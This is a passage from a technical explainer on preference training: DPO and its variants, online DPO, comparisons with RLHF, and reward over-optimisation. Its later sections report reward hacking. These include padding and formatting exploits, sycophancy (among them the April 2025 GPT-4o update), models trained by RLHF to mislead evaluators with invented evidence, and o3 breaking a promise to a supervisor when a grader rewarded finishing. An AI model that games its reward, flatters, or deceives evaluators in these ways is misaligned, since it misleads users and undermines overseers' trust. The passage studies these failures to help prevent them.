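$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

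In pseudocode, the whole method is a few lines:

```
for each batch of preference pairs:
    pc = log-probability of chosen response under policy
    pr = log-probability of rejected response under policy
    rc, rr = the same two numbers under reference model
    gap = (pc - rc) - (pr - rr)
    loss = -average(log(sigmoid(beta * gap)))
    change the policy's parameters to reduce loss
```

### One pair at β = 0.1

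Suppose a pair has these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Policy after training | −42 | −50 |
| Log-ratio to reference | −2 | −12 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Before training, the policy matches the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0)$, or 0.693. After training, the gap between the log-ratios is 10 nats. Multiplying this gap by β = 0.1 gives 1, so the loss falls to $-\ln\sigma(1)$, or 0.313.

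By this measure training has gone well. The rejected response is now about 163,000 times ($e^{12}$) less likely than before, but the chosen response has also become less likely, by a factor of 7.4. Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap, it would be exactly the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −35 and −43, with the chosen response 148 times more likely than at the start.

### Likelihood displacement

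The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability. This is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as a paraphrase of the chosen one. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses.

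DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when a small model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. In one set of experiments, the prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten such prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never".

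To pick its next token, a model represents the text so far as a vector and gives high scores to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between those two tokens' vectors. Both tokens express refusal or denial, and the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. The remaining direction can happen to be similar to the vector for "Yes", in which case training raises the score of "Yes".

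For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how much a pair is likely to cause displacement. Let $S_c$ and $S_r$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\langle S_c,S_r\rangle-\lVert S_c\rVert^2,$$

and it is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. They took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores and trained a model on each group. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' log-probabilities fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Counting how many edits would turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

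The most worrying result comes from a safety experiment meant to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse even more. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and an AI judge marked refusals as better. If both or neither refused, a small reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

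For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in each of these pairs, and often of both. This somewhat weakens the case for on-policy data, because a model that already behaves consistently tends to produce similar responses.

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies:

- *Filtering.* They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length. This raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back.
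- *An added SFT term.* Rewarding the policy for making the chosen response more likely prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
- *More varied responses.* With human-labelled responses from many different models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals didn't fall.

Filtering out at least 85% of the data wastes a lot of work if people labelled it. A developer can avoid much of that waste by dropping pairs whose responses do essentially the same thing before they are labelled. Displacement is also less of a concern when the two responses in a pair differ clearly. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each maths pair had one right and one wrong answer. The chosen responses' log-probabilities didn't fall much, and adding an SFT term made no difference.

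### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Researchers have published dozens of variants of DPO. Four come up most often:

| Method | Main change | Problem it addresses | Reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | Aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one | Overfitting when one response always wins | Yes |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) | Judges each response separately | Data with single labels instead of pairs | Yes |
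| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Uses the average log-probability per token | Length bias and the cost of a reference model | No |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Adds a preference term to the SFT loss | The need for two training stages and a reference model | No |

*IPO.* With one label per pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, as a reward model's does. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to this overfitting. Writing $h$ for the gap between the two log-ratios, IPO's loss is

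$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5 nats. The worked pair has a gap of 10, so its IPO loss is 25, the same as before training, and an IPO update would narrow the gap. But IPO's loss also depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

*KTO.* This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It compares a response's log-ratio to the reference model, written $\ell$, with a baseline $z_0$, the policy's average KL divergence from that model. The loss for a good response is

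$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell-z_0)\big)\big],$$

and for a bad response the sign inside σ flips and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. The two weights let a developer balance a dataset in which, say, thumbs-up clicks far outnumber thumbs-down ones. If $z_0$ is 3 nats after training and both weights are 1, the worked pair's chosen response has a loss of 0.62, up from 0.5 at the start. So KTO does register that the chosen response has become less likely, although the rejected response's loss falls by more, from 0.5 to 0.18. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that KTO's training procedure doesn't follow the exact gradient of its loss, which could in principle stop it from converging.

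*SimPO.* DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens, so long responses have more room to accumulate a large implicit reward. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, training on fixed pairs encourages a link between implicit reward and length, which makes models wordy. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

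$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

If the worked pair's chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.05 and −1.00. SimPO still ranks the rejected response higher, even though DPO's loss has more than halved. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss is 1.39. SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average, so it is set much higher than DPO's β. Geng and colleagues tried values from 2 to 10.

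*ORPO.* A developer can apply ORPO straight to a model that hasn't had SFT. Its loss, which *GPO* (2025) writes out in full, adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$-\log p(y_c\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_c\mid x)}{1-p(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y_r\mid x)}{1-p(y_r\mid x)}\Big).$$

The SFT part pushes up the chosen response's probability directly, so ORPO has some built-in protection against displacement.

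These methods usually produce similar results. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a chat test, averaged over four models. SFT scored 8.13, KTO 8.78, IPO 8.88, ORPO 8.93, SimPO 8.98 and DPO 9.05. On the weak Qwen pairs, Geng and colleagues got an average of 62.4 for Tülu with SimPO and 63.4 with DPO.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of variants, comparing DPO with 19 of them using the same software, optimiser and data. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with each method on pairs built from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The models trained with DPO solved an average of 49.8% of the test problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

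Both findings call for some caution. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so five runs could easily fail to reveal a modest improvement. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO didn't pass the test. Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. At that setting, a chosen response needs an average log-probability 5 nats per token higher than the rejected one's to reach the margin, so SimPO probably had little chance of doing well.

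The order reversed with the 7B model. SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4%, KTO 80.2% and SFT 76.4%. But much of the difference comes from whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format. With a more lenient way of finding the answer, SimPO would score about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%. Li advises staying with plain DPO unless a test at the size of the final model shows that another method works better.

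### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy, but the proof depends on several conditions, none of which fully holds in real training.

*Exact optimisation.* *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that the formula for the best policy holds when the search covers every possible policy. A real network can represent only some of them, and training stops before reaching the best of those.

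DPO and methods that train a separate reward model both usually assume that annotators' comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model. If preferences form cycles or depend on hidden context, DPO's implicit reward has the same faults as an ordinary reward model, so this assumption is no reason to prefer either method.

The comparisons have to cover every response that the policy might write, but in practice they include only two per prompt, often from other models. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data, so any other response could become a thousand times more likely without changing the loss. In RLHF, the policy writes new responses during training, and the reward model and the KL penalty both apply to them. DPO's β controls the log-ratios of the stored responses only, so two runs with the same β can end at quite different KL divergences.

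*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses what happens when some of these conditions fail. If the reward model can't represent people's true preferences but the policy can represent the best behaviour, DPO still reaches that behaviour, while RLHF may not.

RLHF can outperform DPO when data is limited. Suppose a response has $d$ features and only $k$ of them affect its quality. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the small number of relevant features has an error of about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is at least about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. Intuitively, learning what makes a response good can take fewer examples than learning how to write one.

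### Online DPO

Online DPO deals with the coverage problem by generating new pairs during training:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores them. The best becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one.
3. The software updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. After every $s$ updates, the copy of the model that writes the responses receives the policy's new parameters.

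With $s=1$, every response comes from the current policy. If the copy never receives new parameters, the method is ordinary offline DPO on the starting model's responses. Lanchantin and colleagues call the cases in between semi-online. These cases are convenient because many machines can generate responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel, without waiting for the policy to change.

However, the method needs something to score the responses, so it loses one of DPO's main attractions. It can also be unstable. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, $s=100$ was too unstable to use. In their maths runs, keeping the original reference model throughout made responses more likely to suddenly become much shorter, after which accuracy fell. Updating the reference model along with the generating copy helped. Some runs also diverged without warning. Increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam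 optimiser that limits its steps when gradients are tiny, reduced this problem.

Fresh responses don't help if the reward model scoring them is poor. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, and tested it on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the average by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. According to the paper, online training let the policy find and exploit the reward model's biases, while offline training used the reward model only once, to label responses the starting model had already written.

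### DPO against reinforcement learning

The first results favoured DPO, but they are now dated. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. For dialogue, they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a small pretrained model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. PPO is hard to tune, and these baselines may have been weak.

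Work from 2024 was more favorable to PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. *Humanline* (2025) describes agreement in the 2024 work that online training can reach better performance but costs more and is less stable. It also cites a result that PPO on a fixed set of responses does about as well as offline DPO, which suggests that the advantage of online training comes more from the fresh responses than from the algorithm.

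Lanchantin and colleagues tested this more directly. They started each run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varied only how often DPO got new responses, and used GRPO as the reinforcement learning method. An automatic check scored the maths answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
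| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO got about half of the available gain in each column, well short of the methods that used fresh responses. Online DPO and GRPO were level on maths, and each scored higher than the other on one of the chat tests. Even $s=100$, which failed on chat, reached 58.9 on Math500. The chat scores may somewhat overstate how well the online methods did, because their responses grew longer during training and the reward model tended to give longer responses higher scores. To limit this, the researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose which saved models to test.

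In Li's experiments, the advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO depended on the model and the task. A token-level version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5B model, compared with 49.1% for DPO in a separate set of runs. With the 0.5B model, GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%, and used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods. The smaller model probably wrote too few correct solutions to learn from. On MATH, a harder test, GRPO led by less than a tenth of a point at 1.5B. Li had no reinforcement learning results for the 3B and 7B models, so it is unknown whether GRPO would also lead at those sizes.

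*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms over about 3,500 runs, but Li points out that it used a single model size. The comparison therefore can't show whether the ranking changes with scale.

DPO sometimes outperforms reinforcement learning. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finetuned a model that writes plans for an agent to follow. Plans from the DPO version succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 18% for the version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. This is weak evidence because the difference is only nine solved instructions.

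The choice of training data can matter more than the choice of method. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO for summarising news articles when the available human preferences were about Reddit summaries. For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT on a larger model's summaries of news articles did better than all five. An AI judge preferred the finetuned model's summaries to the human-written references 83% of the time, but they were much less varied.

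### Settings for a DPO run

Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training service, recommends starting with the usual settings of β = 0.1 and a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, which is lower than for SFT. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after people discovered how low the learning rate had to be. Zephyr-β, the model that made DPO popular, came out five months after the method.

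A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A pair's loss falls to 0.313 when the gap between its two log-ratios reaches 1/β nats, which is 1 nat at β = 1, 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01.

Li trained for three epochs, or passes through the data. Starting with one is safer, for the same reason as with reward models. A developer can add another if accuracy on held-out pairs is still rising.

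The starting model should already be able to write responses like those in the pairs. If other models wrote those responses, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen ones, then using the resulting model as both the starting policy and the reference model.

The reference model never changes in offline DPO, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store two numbers per pair, which takes less than a megabyte for 50,000 pairs. Lambert says this halves peak memory compared with keeping both models loaded. Precomputing also leaves much less practical reason to choose SimPO or ORPO just to avoid a reference model. The stored values become invalid if the chat template or the truncation length changes.

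Training software typically reports the loss, the average gap between implicit rewards and the *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. All three can look healthy during a bad run, so two further checks are worthwhile:

- *The chosen response's implicit reward.* If it falls steadily below zero, the chosen responses are becoming less likely. The worked pair would count as accurate with a chosen reward of −0.2. Some decline is common and may be harmless, so the next step is to read what the model now writes.
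- *The policy's own probabilities.* Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −60 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −58 and −38. The loss is again 0.313 and the pair counts as accurate, yet the policy is still about 500 million times more likely to write the rejected response.

### When to use which

Offline DPO is the natural choice for a developer who has good pairs but no trustworthy way to score new responses. Such developers include small teams and those working in languages that reward models handle badly or on subjects only an expert can judge. Offline DPO takes little enough compute to run several times, so a developer can compare datasets instead of algorithms. Lambert recommends that most people start with DPO or a similar method on AI-labelled pairs.

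Online training is worthwhile when the scorer is reliable on the policy's own responses and the policy already produces some good ones. Mathematics and code with automatic checks meet these conditions best. For general chat, a developer should first test the reward model on fresh responses, as with any RLHF run. Semi-online DPO is a sensible next step from offline DPO because it keeps the same loss and needs only a pair of responses for each update, while GRPO trains on a whole group.

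A developer can also use both in sequence, starting with offline DPO to learn from existing human judgements and then running a short online stage to correct faults that appear only in the new policy's responses. Over-optimisation remains a risk with either method, since DPO can push its implicit reward too far even without a separate reward model to exploit.

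## When the model exploits the reward

In the example with three possible responses, reinforcement learning favoured response C because its reward was 2. Suppose this score is an error and C is really worth 0, the same as A. Training never uses the true values, so it produces the same policies as before:

| | Before training | β = 2.2 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
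| True value | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

Weak optimization helps slightly, because it takes probability from the worthless response A and gives some to B, the only good one. The true value peaks at about 0.32 when β is 2.2. Stronger optimization moves probability from B to C, and at β = 0.25 the policy almost always writes a worthless response. The measured reward keeps rising as optimization gets stronger, so a developer who picked the policy with the highest reward would pick the worst of the four.

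Reward exploitation is also known as reward hacking or over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Over Optimization*, Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model that can only approximate what people want.

### Errors in the reward model and errors in the judgements

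Response C could have got its score in two ways. The comparisons may have included nothing like it, and the reward model scored it wrongly. Anyone who compared B with C would then pick B, so a few new labels would correct the score. Alternatively, annotators may have preferred C because it looked right and they had no time to check it. The reward model would then have learned their preference correctly and would have high accuracy on held-out pairs, and more labels from the same people would reinforce the mistake.

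In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, which is a well-known example of a judgement error. Nearly all controlled experiments on over-optimisation leave out such errors because they use a model instead of people to define the truth.

### The gold-reward experiment

Following the true value of a policy throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by putting a reward model in the annotators' place:

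1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, defined which responses were good.
2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen.
3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored its responses with the gold model.

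The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its data. A larger $b$ makes the gold score fall earlier and more steeply. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With the made-up values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the score peaks at 4 nats and loses all its gain by 16 nats. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain lasts longer and disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

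Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they chose the one for best-of-$n$ using results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it later fit new results up to $n$ = 60,000.

Three things could plausibly change the curve:

- *Reward model size.* Larger reward models gave a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same and $b$ shrank.
- *Amount of data.* More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, while a single pass through four times as much data was much better.
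- *Policy size.* A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better level. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

Random noise in the scores can't by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, on average, so selecting for higher scores still helps, but half as much as it appears to. For true quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. Gao and colleagues think errors like this account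 for most of the $b$ term, though they didn't test that directly.

These models are small by today's standards, but newer work points the same way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70B gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. In their theoretical model, the gain in true value over the reference model is at most

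$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, so they can't help anyone find a response better than the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further movement can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

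The peak gold scores in their experiments grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, even when random labelling noise changed a third of the labels. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than that for this exact curve. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted stored samples instead of training a policy.

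### The same curve under DPO

DPO also over-optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula above fitted these curves well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

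At low values of β, the largest model (6.9B parameters) usually performed best within the first quarter of an epoch, a single pass through the data, and then got worse. One epoch can therefore be too long, so developers should save and test several versions during training. The decline also depended on model size and training method. The 1B model started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

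Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards had a clear relationship with the win rate, so the ordinary training curves did not show when a model was exploiting the reward. A policy can keep improving its fit to the stored pairs while its other responses, which the loss does not measure, get worse.

### Length and formatting

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests a common cause for most exploits. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so very different responses can get the same score, and training favours whichever kind is easiest to produce. Making an answer longer, tidier or more agreeable is easier than making it more accurate.

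Human preference data already contain the link with length. Chang and colleagues measured the average responses in three datasets while choosing prompts for Rufus-Air:

| Dataset | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 1,055 | 624 | 69% |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 | 18% |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 | 8% |

Labels that favour longer answers aren't necessarily wrong, since a longer answer often contains more useful material. Problems start when training pushes answers beyond the lengths in the data. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers to prompts where people would have preferred short ones.

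Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't necessarily prevent it from exploiting the reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward much better for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and better when the KL divergence was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature available.

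Formatting can fool an AI judge even when the judge has the right answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems. The judge, another model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared each solution with the correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5. Without any restraint, the 0.5B policy began adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while answer accuracy peaked early. A 1.5B policy did even worse, falling from 37.5% of problems solved before training to 1.9% afterwards.

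A larger judge would probably be harder to exploit. But Microsoft AI also found that its AI judges pushed responses towards heavier formatting, so the problem isn't limited to tiny models.

### Agreeing with the user and persuading the evaluator

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to fix than excess length because it can come from the judgements themselves. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. In human comparisons from HH-RLHF, they found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so comparisons weren't the only cause.

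Those assistants are now old, but the incentive remains whenever the person asking a question also judges the answer. Someone who believes a false claim has no obvious reason to mark down a response that agrees with it.

A policy can also get better at making wrong answers look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. Some of the reading answers used invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some of the programs passed the simple tests people tried but failed others.

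Wrong answers that convinced the evaluator got a high reward, so training made such answers more common, although nobody set out to train these models to deceive. Later models are more accurate, but people also ask them harder questions, and the answers are more difficult to check in a few minutes.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 exposed hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

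Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before the release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released it. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions that the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

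The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because, like the new reward signal, it measured whether users liked the responses. The testers' unease was the best independent evidence OpenAI had. *CharacterFlywheel* had similar trouble with clicks and stopped using them as a direct reward.

### Learning to please the grader

Padding and flattery exploit particular weaknesses. A capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

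Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model is following the grader. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one thing and the developer or users want the opposite. They finetuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to do what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

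The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested saved versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
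| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models also followed the grader's coding style preferences more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

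This is only indirect evidence about preference training. The documents described an automatic code grader, and all the tests involved coding. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to that setting and say that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of its reward in conversations. Nobody has run the same experiment on a series of models trained against a preference reward. If those models learn to follow the grader, fixing the reward model's biases one at a time won't be enough, because the policy will adapt to whatever the next reward model scores highly.

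### How much the remedies help

Most remedies target errors in the reward model, and researchers usually test them with a gold reward. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. These are win rates against reference responses, according to the gold model:

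| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO variant, one reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Advantage sign robustness | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, reinforcement learning with one reward model left both policies worse than SFT.

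**Ensembles** score each response with several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. Here the ensemble undid most of the damage on AlpacaFarm but added almost nothing to SFT, and on summaries it did worse than a single reward model. Its members were smaller than the single model to keep the comparison fair, but larger members didn't fix the Pythia policy either. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced exploitation, as well as work in which the members all rewarded the same irrelevant features, an error an ensemble can't detect because its members agree.

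**Length correction** removes one known error. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the relationship between KL divergence and win rate changed, but the win rate still rose and then fell. They suspect the penalty may even have made over-optimisation worse. A length penalty remains reasonable when responses are too long, as Amazon's were, but the policy can still exploit other features.

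**Fresh comparisons** address the cause more directly, because people judge the responses the policy has started to write. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k).$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about $0.69\,bd$ to the gold score, so four rounds would add about $1.39\,bd$ over a single round. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The calculation must fail when the rounds become very short. The weekly model updates during Anthropic's 2022 data collection are some practical evidence for the approach.

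Early stopping works only if the developer can tell when to stop. In Ono and colleagues' run with Pythia 1B, the gold score peaked at around 100 nats and then fell. Stopping there would have kept the gain, but developers don't have a gold model, so they need people or an independent judge to find the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

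**Gradient regularisation** relies on the idea that exploits tend to be fragile. Changing a few brackets in a correct solution barely affects its quality, but if a wrong solution scores well because of its brackets, the same change may cost it most of its reward. Ackermann and colleagues therefore steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward. With $J$ for the expected reward and $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, they maximise

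$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where γ sets the strength of the second term. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and also judged the results:

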